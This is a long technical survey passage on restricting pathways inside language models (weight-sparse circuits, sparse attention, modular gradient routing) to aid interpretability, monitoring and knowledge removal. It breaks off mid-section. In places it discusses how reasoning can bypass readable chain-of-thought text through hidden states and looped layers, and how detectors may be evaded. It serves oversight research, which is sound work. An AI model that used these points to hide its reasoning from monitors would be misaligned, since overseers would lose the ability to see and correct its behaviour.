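# Restricting Information Pathways Inside AI Models for Monitoring and Control

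## How information moves inside a language model and why one might restrict it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017 in which most parts can affect most other parts. This makes the model hard to oversee, because a single computation spreads over many parts and no single switch turns off a given ability. One response is to restrict the model's pathways, the routes by which one part can affect another, either while the model runs or through the updates that training makes to it. Starting from the ordinary transformer, designers have deleted most of the connections between neurons, limited which words can draw on which, passed information through narrow channels, confined an ability to a detachable module, and made long reasoning go through text that people can read.

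### One token's path

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take "The capital of France is" and follow the last token, "is". The model looks up a list of numbers for it, the embedding (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters). That list is the starting value of the residual stream at this position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

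$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling. Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$: numbers that the model computes internally and that people cannot read directly.

The attention term moves information between positions, and it is the only way information about "France" can reach "is". Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a query vector from the stream at "is", and a key vector and a value vector from every position up to and including "is". It weights each value by how well the corresponding key matches the query, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at "is". A connection from one position to another within one head is called an attention edge.

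The MLP term, also known as the feed-forward layer, applies the same transformation at every position, without using information from other positions. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to map it into a wider space, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number there, and uses another matrix to map the result back to the original size. Each unit in the wider space is a neuron. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour, in which attention mostly routes and combines information while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts.

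After the last layer, the model converts the top hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software samples one token, say "Paris", appends it to the text, and runs the stack again with "Paris" in the newest position. This loop also produces a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

Every layer only adds to the stream, so a later layer can read any earlier layer's output directly. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so 1,056 components (1,024 heads and 32 feed-forward layers) share one vector. That allows more than half a million pairs in which one component can feed another, not counting links between positions.

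### Which way information can travel

At each new position, a language model takes in the token it just sampled, and every attention layer also draws on stored results from all the earlier positions. Those results can hold intermediate work that never appeared in the text. A chain of thought is therefore an incomplete record even of the information the model carries from one step to the next.

However, hidden states carry information only from lower layers to higher ones. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ can use an earlier position's hidden states only from layers below $\ell$. If a 32-layer model computes something in layer 20 at "France", only layers 21 to 32 can use it at "is" and at every later position. Information from the top layer returns to the bottom only through the sampled token. *Latent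 Recurrent Transformer* (2026) cites this constraint as a reason to change the design, since early layers have no direct access to the more processed states of previous tokens, even though the model has already computed them.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture the layers stacked vertically and the text running left to right. Unreadable paths then go up or to the right, never down. A chain of dependent steps too long for the stack must therefore pass through text at some point. They call the length of the longest run that avoids text "opaque serial depth". The need to pass through text is the main structural reason to expect a chain of thought to reveal something about hard reasoning. It doesn't apply to reasoning short enough to fit inside the stack, and it doesn't guarantee that the written words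 mean what they appear to mean.

Standard transformers follow this rule, but designers can build models that don't. Wang and colleagues built one that combines the previous position's top hidden state with the sampled token's embedding and feeds the result into the bottom of the network. At 1 billion parameters, it matched or approached standard transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens, which gives developers an incentive to use this design.

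Looped transformers are a milder case. They send hidden states through the same layers again before producing a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, runs its 22 layers twice (Raschka, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*). This is equivalent to a 44-layer stack in which information still cannot move from later layers back to earlier ones, so looping lengthens the unreadable stretch of computation by a fixed factor. Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI had looped part of its Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (quoted in Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*). Raschka thinks looping is likely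 but points out that this figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

### How much a token carries, and how much a vector

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of $2^{17}$, or 131,072, tokens conveys at most 17 bits, and less if the choice was partly predictable. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits, about 3,900 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same calculation for a vector of 2,560 numbers and gets a ratio of about 2,700. *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists information that sampling discards, including the alternatives to the chosen token, their relative probabilities, the salience of different parts of the context, and the model's uncertainty.

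But 65,536 is the vector's storage size, which is only an upper limit on the information it contains. The vector may contain far less, because training rewards good predictions rather than full vectors, and later layers can decode only some of the patterns that the numbers could encode.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of a vector's nominal capacity a model can use. They froze a model, put a single adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned only that vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B could recover passages of up to 1,568 tokens this way, with at least 99% of tokens correct. On passages from books, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty by an average of about 4,870 bits. The figure was about 2,120 bits for Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors hold 2,048 numbers stored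 in 32,768 bits. Both results are little more than one bit per number, or about 7% of the nominal capacity.

That is close to the quantity that *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) recommends for such comparisons, the number of dimensions times the *reliable* bits in each. On Kuratov and colleagues' numbers, the vector's advantage over a 17-bit token shrinks from 3,900-fold to less than 300-fold, which is still large. They also tuned each vector for one text at the model's input, so their result shows what a model can read out of a well-chosen vector. Hidden states in ordinary use may carry much less information that matters.

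How much information a hidden state provides also depends on who is reading it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define usable information as the amount by which seeing the data improves the best prediction an observer with limited computing power can make. Processing a signal can increase this quantity by making the encoding easier to read, although in Shannon's classical theory processing never adds information about the signal's source. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) infers that a simple predictor may extract almost nothing about a fact that a hidden state fully determines. A small classifier used for oversight may therefore fail to detect information at layer 10 that the model goes on to use at layer 30.

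The capacity of a narrow channel also adds up over many steps. A thousand tokens of reasoning can together carry up to 17,000 bits, so a tight limit on each step can still let a long answer carry a lot of information.

### Shared neurons and learned experts

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, so an overseer can't simply read off the active concepts or switch off unwanted ones neuron by neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are *nearly* perpendicular. A model can give each concept one of these directions, though the concepts then interfere slightly with each other. Setting a neuron to zero therefore does some damage to every concept that shares it.

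Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Neurons with mixed meanings can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to represent each feature separately. But they think permissive designs allow superposition and other designs might prevent it, which is the argument for building restrictions in from the start instead of trying to separate mixed meanings in a finished model.

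Some widely used models already contain parts that switch on and off. In a mixture-of-experts layer, several feed-forward networks (the experts) replace the usual single network, and a small learned router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then hold many more parameters than it uses for any one token. This separation is of little use to an overseer, because the router learns whatever assignment helps prediction and efficiency and isn't trained to send all of virology, say, to one expert. The experts also all add to the same residual stream, and attention carries their output to later positions, where the router may have chosen different experts.

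### Restricting the computation, restricting the learning

Cutting an attention edge or switching off a module stops certain information from reaching certain parts of the model during the forward computation. Another kind of restriction controls which parameters learn from which data during training.

Training adjusts parameters by following the gradient, the set of small changes that would reduce the model's error. Gradients run backwards along the routes that information took forwards, so errors at later positions in the text change the computation at earlier ones. Sheffield and colleagues remark that this happens constantly in the middle of a transformer, and it trains hidden states to carry information that will be useful later in the text. Sampling a token breaks the backward route, because no gradient passes through the chosen token into the computation that produced it. In Wang and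 colleagues' design, however, gradients run back through the recycled hidden states, so training can shape those states into any code that works, whether or not people can read it.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, set the two kinds of restriction separately. Their networks have a core and several small add-on modules, one for each sensitive subject. Each batch of text on a sensitive subject runs forward through both the core and that subject's module. The batch always updates the module but updates the core only with a chosen probability. The routing is determined by labels on the data, not by a learned router. Choosing which parameters each training example may update is known as gradient routing. With a higher probability of updating the core, the model learns the subject better, but less of that learning stays in the module.

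Either restriction on its own leaves gaps that the other might cover. Switching off a module achieves little if the core learned the same material. A model whose parameters never learned from virology papers can still attend to one that a user pastes into the prompt.

### Understanding, detecting, removing

People restrict pathways for different purposes, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

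To show that a restriction helps people *understand* a computation, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that is enough to produce some behaviour. They test it by ablation, which means setting parts to zero or to their average value. The behaviour should survive when they ablate everything outside the circuit, and fail when they ablate the circuit itself. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit that passes both tests may still be one of several mechanisms doing the same job, which would make the explanation partial. They add that a correct and causally tested explanation does not automatically give people control, since other parts of the network can compensate for a disabled part.

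*Detecting* that a model is using some ability requires no such explanation. A detector should be judged by how often it catches real cases and how often it raises false alarms, measured on inputs unlike the ones used to build it, and preferably on models under some pressure to evade it. A detector can do well on these measures by relying on a side effect of the behaviour, which may be good enough as long as the side effect persists.

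*Removing* an ability is the hardest to demonstrate, because testing a model's behaviour can confirm that an ability is present but not that it is absent. A model may fail every question on a subject and still hold the knowledge in a form that a little training would bring back. Roland and colleagues therefore fine-tune each restricted model on 512 sequences of the forbidden material, about half a million tokens, and measure the best version that results. The fair comparison is with a model that was never trained on the material. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary. Anyone with enough data and compute can teach the model the subject from scratch.

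A network whose circuits are easy to interpret may still be able to do what its overseers fear, and a module that can be removed without damaging the rest of the network may be as hard to interpret as any other network.

### Counting the cost

Restrictions usually make a model worse, and most experiments report this as a rise in loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Loss is precise and takes little compute to measure, but it is hard to tell whether a rise of, say, 2.5% is large. Benchmark scores mean more to most readers, but small models often score near chance on the harder tests, which can hide a real difference.

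Roland and colleagues translate loss into training compute because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. They train an unrestricted baseline, fit a curve to its loss during training, and find the point at which the baseline had the same loss as the restricted model. The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that the baseline had completed by then. A ratio of 1 means the restricted model matches the fully trained baseline, and 0.5 means it is only as good as a baseline stopped halfway. When the aim is to remove the model's ability on a forbidden subject, the ratio should stay near 1 on general text and fall as low as possible on that subject.

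A rough conversion is possible without the full curve. *Assume* that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. Matching a loss that is higher by a factor $r$ then takes $r^{1/0.05} = r^{20}$ times less compute:

| Rise in loss | Factor in compute | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1.025^{20} \approx 1.6$ | about 0.61 |
| 8% | $1.08^{20} \approx 4.7$ | about 0.21 |

On this assumption, an 8% rise wastes nearly four-fifths of the training compute. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. With −0.1 the two factors would be about 1.3 and 2.2, and with −0.03 about 2.3 and 13. Real curves differ between datasets and tend to flatten towards a floor however much compute is used, so a ratio read off a fitted baseline curve is more reliable than one calculated from this formula.

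## Sparse weights: giving each neuron only a few connections

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron in a feed-forward layer reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. If the stream has 2,048 numbers, each neuron has 4,096 connections. Each connection has a weight that multiplies whatever passes along it, so a weight of zero is the same as no connection. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which nearly all of these weights are zero.

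They expected this to discourage superposition and leave fewer routes to trace. A neuron with a handful of connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of channels (the individual numbers in the stream), so each concept should tend to occupy only a few.

### Training with most weights at zero

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and are trained on Python code. After each update, the training program keeps the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the fraction kept falls steadily to its target, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. The optimiser still computes gradients for deleted weights, so a connection can return if an update moves its weight far enough from zero to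 be kept at the next cut.

The token embeddings are sparse too. The one large exception is a dense table that maps the latest token directly to scores for the next one. This table is easy to interpret because it only records which tokens tend to follow which, and it means the sparse part of the model doesn't have to memorise common pairs.

A milder limit applies to activations, the values that neurons and channels take on a particular input. At each stage, only the largest quarter of the values pass through, and the rest become zero. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

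With the total number of weights fixed, deleting more of them made circuits smaller and predictions worse. Widening the model while holding the number of *nonzero* weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. That is encouraging for larger models, but Gao and colleagues had trouble preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits, so there seems to be some tradeoff between prediction and simplicity even at a fixed sparsity.

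### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it follows a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. Their units are very fine. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel (one number in a head's query, key or value vector), or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node $i$ has a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if the program ablates it by freezing it at its average value over the pretraining data. The search looks for masks that minimise

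$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of keeping a node. A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the program attaches an adjustable number to each node, keeps the node when that number is positive, and uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the jump. The same masks apply to every prompt and every token position. At the end, the program adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the right continuation.

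The sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss, averaged over the tasks. The gap held across the range of target losses tested.

The search ensures that a circuit is sufficient for its task. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was necessary by ablating only the circuit. Performance on the task fell sharply, even though the circuit contained only a tiny fraction of the model's nodes.

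### Closing a string, step by step

They then worked through three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a researcher-day on each. The string-closing circuit is the smallest, with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the unfinished line `print("hello`, the opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, `("`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`.

1. At the position of `("`, two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read the token's embedding. One is a quote detector, positive for both `("` and `('`. The other is a quote-type classifier, positive for `("` and negative for `('`. Each writes to its own channel of the stream.
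2. In layer 10, one attention head reads the detector as its key and the classifier as its value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. Query and key match well only at the opening quotation mark, so that is where the head attends.
4. The head copies the value from there to the last position. Here the value is positive, which makes `")` more likely. After `('` it would be negative, and `')` would become more likely.

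Gao and colleagues checked the third step by fixing the query at a constant across all the pretraining text. Loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant describes the query fairly well but not perfectly.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Across the full training data, only some of the circuit's nodes respond to a single concept. The explanation therefore describes what these parts do when a string needs closing, but gives little information about the other 32 edges.

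### Predicting a failure from a circuit

Another task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. The model has to keep track of open brackets, but an attention head's weights sum to one, so it can only average a signal over positions, not add it up.

In the circuit, the embedding of an opening bracket sets three channels of the residual stream, and a head in layer 2 combines them into an "open bracket" signal. This head gives nearly equal weight to every position, so it writes the average of the signal over the whole context into a single channel. If that average is high enough, a head in layer 4 makes the model more likely to output `]]`.

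An average can stand in for a count only if the length of the text stays about the same. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 40 give 0.05, the same as one in 20. The circuit should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat, and stray brackets earlier in the file should make it misclassify a flat list as nested.

Both errors occurred in the full, unpruned model. Placing a code comment with unmatched brackets before a flat list made it predict `]]`, and lengthening a nested list made it predict `]` as the averaging channel's value fell. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long nested lists.

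This is the paper's strongest evidence that the circuits explain the model's behavior, because the explanation predicted errors on inputs that nobody had used to find it. Dense models share this failure, which suggests that they take an average too, though a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

The explanation needed more manual work than the string-closing one. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. Their explanation covers six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network. It leaves out 59 other attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. In their partial explanation of the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, one head copies the variable's name onto the `set()` token where the program defines the variable, and a later head uses the name to find that token again.

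These findings concern Python syntax, and the experiments did not test whether such circuits help detect deception or remove dangerous knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### When a pruned circuit misdescribes the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on two-layer models with between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, using simple English stories instead of code. The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third task, telling questions from statements, two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, but by a smaller margin.

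Drori also found a reason to doubt that the circuits reveal what the model does, because pruning can find an accurate circuit for something the model never does. In one task, the model continues a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, and ran the pruning again. It found a circuit that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

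Drori also compared nodes before and after pruning. One head attended strongly from the last token to the name in the full model, but evenly to all tokens in the pruned circuit. It still worked because the surviving value channels responded only to names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

The most informative test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Every example used for pruning had one male and one female name, so the pronoun could be predicted either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender of the second. The second rule always fails when both names have the same gender, yet the full model got 81% of those cases right, so it can't have been relying on that rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from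 different random starts. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many found a circuit that used only the second rule.

According to a reply to the post, the search in a large network can choose deletions whose side effects cancel out and leave almost any answer it rewards. The reply proposes letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, since a faithful circuit should keep working whichever ones are removed. Normalisation also helps unfaithful circuits score well. The model rescales the stream to a standard size before the final prediction, so when pruning has removed most contributions, rescaling amplifies the few that remain. Holding the original scaling fixed made the circuits much larger. They then generalised better in Drori's larger model but worse in the smaller one, so this is at best a partial fix.

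Some of this may not carry over to the original experiments. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because that gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have been more faithful, but would have taken about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that freezing nodes at their averages is a weak test. A stricter test gives each deleted node values drawn from ordinary text, and it was much harder to pass in their early experiments.

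Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that sparse training may still be sound. The bracket-counting result supports this, because the predicted errors appeared in the unpruned model, so pruning can't have created them. But that result covers only one circuit out of 20, and the 16-fold figure depends on pruning throughout.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of circuits. They picked weights from the feed-forward layers and tried to explain when each one matters across all the text a model normally sees.

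Their program sets a weight to zero and records the passages where the model's predictions change most. It shows those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, for example "the current token is `import` or `from`". To score a rule, the program sets the weight to zero only where the rule doesn't apply, and then only where it does.

Suppose removing a weight entirely raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only on tokens that match the rule leaves a rise of 0.0001, so the rule recovers 75% of the effect. Restoring it only on the *other* tokens leaves a rise of 0.00035, which recovers 12.5%. A rule passes if the first percentage is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes rules that would otherwise pass by matching nearly every position.

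| Model | Weights at zero | Explained, one test on new text | Explained reliably over ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | about 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | about 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | none | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model with 70 million parameters | none | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages in the last two columns refer to nonzero weights. Changing which language model wrote the rules shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

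Explanations of single weights can be more specific than explanations of neurons. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights among these nine matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may exist because few weights in the dense models had a large effect on their own, which left little to explain. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights lacked a reliable rule. Some of those weights may have a clear role that the method can't express. The rules use only a token and its near neighbours, so they could not describe a weight that matters "inside an open string". A rule that predicts when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the computation.

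### Few active neurons instead of few connections

Limiting how many neurons are active at once gives some of the same benefits without removing any connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each feed-forward layer had 8,192 neurons, with only 8 active on any token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to guess which new passages would activate that neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing.

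This model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model to reach that loss. Korznikov and colleagues also found circuits for 15 individual prompts, and 14 of them needed fewer than about 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Each circuit explains a single prediction, and the neuron counts exclude attention. The circuits also come from setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's doubts about pruning apply here too. A neuron in this model may be easy to describe, but it still connects to the whole stream, so tracing its inputs is as laborious as in a dense network.

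### Why sparse weights are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much training and inference compute as dense models of comparable capability.

A model with a thousandth of the connections takes more computing because graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply whole blocks of adjacent numbers at once. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on these units and about 60 trillion on its other units. The surviving weights are scattered through each matrix, so any block consists almost entirely of zeros. The program can either multiply the zeros anyway or pick out the weights one by one on the slower units. When fewer than about 1% of the weights were nonzero, using the slower units was faster.

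Training gains even less from sparsity. A deleted weight may return, so the program needs a gradient for every position in the matrix, and computing these gradients means multiplying two dense matrices. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, deleted or not, and the matrices are much denser during the first half of training. A regular pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights, suits the hardware better but can at most double the speed. Special chips wouldn't remove the problem, because wiring that can connect any weight to any location takes up space that a dense design would use for arithmetic.

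Gao and colleagues think better software and optimisation could greatly reduce the compute needed, but conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of frontier models. The circuits can also be hard to interpret. In the harder tasks they studied, some nodes already do several jobs, and some carry information in how strongly they fire, so a label such as "inside a list" explains only part of their role. Complex behaviour in a capable model would produce enormous circuits and may have no simple description. A year later, Barez and colleagues still listed compute and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved problems.

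### Starting from a dense model

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to pretrain new models as a downside of the approach, but one worth accepting because the circuits are so clean. The paper addresses this downside by using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one with the same number of layers, and linked the two with maps called bridges. Before each attention or feed-forward step, one map translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and another translates it back. Training rewards predicting text, translating accurately in both directions, and matching the dense model's predictions in hybrid runs, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through.

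They tested the bridges by using them to steer a four-layer dense model. In the first test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string. They calculated how much the sparse model's quote-type channel would have to change to match its value for a single-quoted string, then passed that change over the bridge. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. The second test used a channel in another sparse model that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which end in a colon. Steering this channel on a prompt ending in `return True` made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker.

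So a concept from the sparse model can correspond to something that influences the dense model's output, but two such cases don't show that the dense model computes the concept by the same steps. The bridges also require training a sparse model. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow, important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, but they have not tried this.

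Deleting weights from a finished model would take much less compute. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image classifiers, retrained them to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". The circuits had about a third as many weights after 70% pruning and a ninth as many after 90%, but only because weights had been removed throughout the model. They had slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits, which used 15% of all nodes on average.

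That is a reason to be careful with the 16-fold figure, which is based on edge counts. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models, so the advantage probably doesn't come only from counting edges. However, Drori later criticised the pruning method that produced those node counts. Zhang's models were also far denser than those of Gao and colleagues, and had learned their solutions before any weights were removed. Sparsity may simplify a computation only if it is extreme, or only if the model is sparse while it learns.

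Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite the weights instead of deleting them. They approximate a dense matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$, with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses $A$ and $B$ to minimise

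$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$$

within a fixed budget of nonzero entries. Here $h$ is an input that the matrix receives on ordinary text, so the approximation is most accurate where the model uses it most.

The first experiments replaced a single feed-forward matrix in models ranging from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen3.5-27B. The resulting circuits needed fewer edges than those from other ways of splitting up the same matrix, including exact factorisations into dense matrices. The saving therefore comes from the sparse connections rather than from factorising alone.

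Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small was harder because the errors build up from layer to layer. The loss was 3.90 and fell to 3.44 after Yan and colleagues retrained the nonzero entries. A model they pretrained with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, not counting the text GPT-2 was originally trained on, and the pretraining used 2.9 billion. The two models' circuits were of similar quality on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the decomposed model's circuits harmed performance, as intended, while ablating the pretrained model's circuits did little or no harm.

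The comparison used about 68% zero weights, and the pretrained model had no limit on its activations. Gao and colleagues' clearest circuits came from much sparser models, so we don't yet know whether decomposition can produce anything as legible as the string-closing circuit. Yan and colleagues also found that their units interact, and warn against assuming that each is independent or stands for a single concept. For the largest model, their evidence covers one matrix out of hundreds.

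## Sparse attention: cutting the links between token positions

Sparse weights limit which neurons can affect which others, but an attention head with very few weights can still draw on every token in the text. The head in Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit, for example, averaged over the whole context. Ordinary attention links each token to every earlier one, so a 512-token passage has about 131,000 attention edges per head, and nearly all of them carry some information. If training removed most of these edges, a person might be able to see which earlier tokens a prediction drew on.

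### Sparse attention built for speed

Many large models already use sparse attention, but their developers adopted it to reduce computation. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A fixed window avoids this by letting each token attend only to the most recent few hundred or few thousand tokens. Top-k selection scores all earlier tokens with a quick calculation, then applies standard attention only to the k highest-scoring ones.

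In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a small "indexer" that gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s).$$

The indexer computes $w$ and $q$ from the current token's hidden state and $k$ from the earlier token's, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. All the heads in a layer then attend to the same 2,048 top-scoring tokens. DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the model's attention, summed over heads, and then trained the whole model on 944 billion tokens with the selection switched on. DeepSeek found no substantial drop in performance on short or long texts compared with the dense predecessor.

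At the end of a 128,000-token text, the 2,048 selected tokens are about 1.6% of the total. That is still far too many for a person to go through at every layer, and the attention weights are spread across the selected tokens as before.

The design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is harder to interpret because the model blends neighbouring tokens into single entries before selecting any. *SPIN* (2026), a paper on speeding up the indexer, reports fourfold compression, and each entry draws on two adjacent groups, so one link can point to a mixture of eight tokens. Other layers compress much longer stretches into each entry. In return, with a million-token context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for stored attention results. *SPIN* lists GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and LongCat-2.0 as other large models with this kind of attention.

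These papers evaluate sparse attention by speed and accuracy. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, 2025) does the same, comparing six methods that need no retraining on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, with up to 95% of attention removed. It found that larger sparse models outperformed smaller dense ones when both used the same amount of compute. Speed and accuracy therefore give developers good reasons to make attention sparse, but no reason to make it legible.

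### Why a small weight still passes information

Softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into weights, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is always positive, so a weight reaches zero only if its score is minus infinity (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021, *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*). A weight of 0.001 shrinks the source token's value vector a thousandfold but keeps its direction, and a later layer can enlarge it again. Barez and colleagues describe something similar in feed-forward layers, where an activation function designed to suppress all but the strongest neurons left the weak ones carrying many mixed concepts, and the next normalisation step amplified those neurons' outputs.

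Penalising large attention weights would therefore just produce many small ones. Ignoring weights below a cutoff doesn't work either. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) notes that a model that depends on information from one token need not give that token the highest weight. Any cutoff may then keep irrelevant links and drop a necessary one.

SPARTAN is a transformer that predicts how objects in a scene will move, with gates that can close a link completely. Lei and colleagues tested it in simulated worlds, where they knew which objects affect which and could check the links it learned. In a version of the video game Pong, the learned links differed from the true set by 1.5 links on average, compared with 6.4 for ordinary attention. In a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the figures were 1.2 and 6.3. The figures for ordinary attention use the best possible cutoff,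 chosen using the true links. SPARTAN's predictions were also slightly more accurate. Language models can't be checked this way because nobody knows their true links.

### Gates on a finished language model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took SPARTAN's layer and put it into language models that had already finished training. For each head, and each pair of a token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, the layer draws a gate at random:

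$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bern}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big).$$

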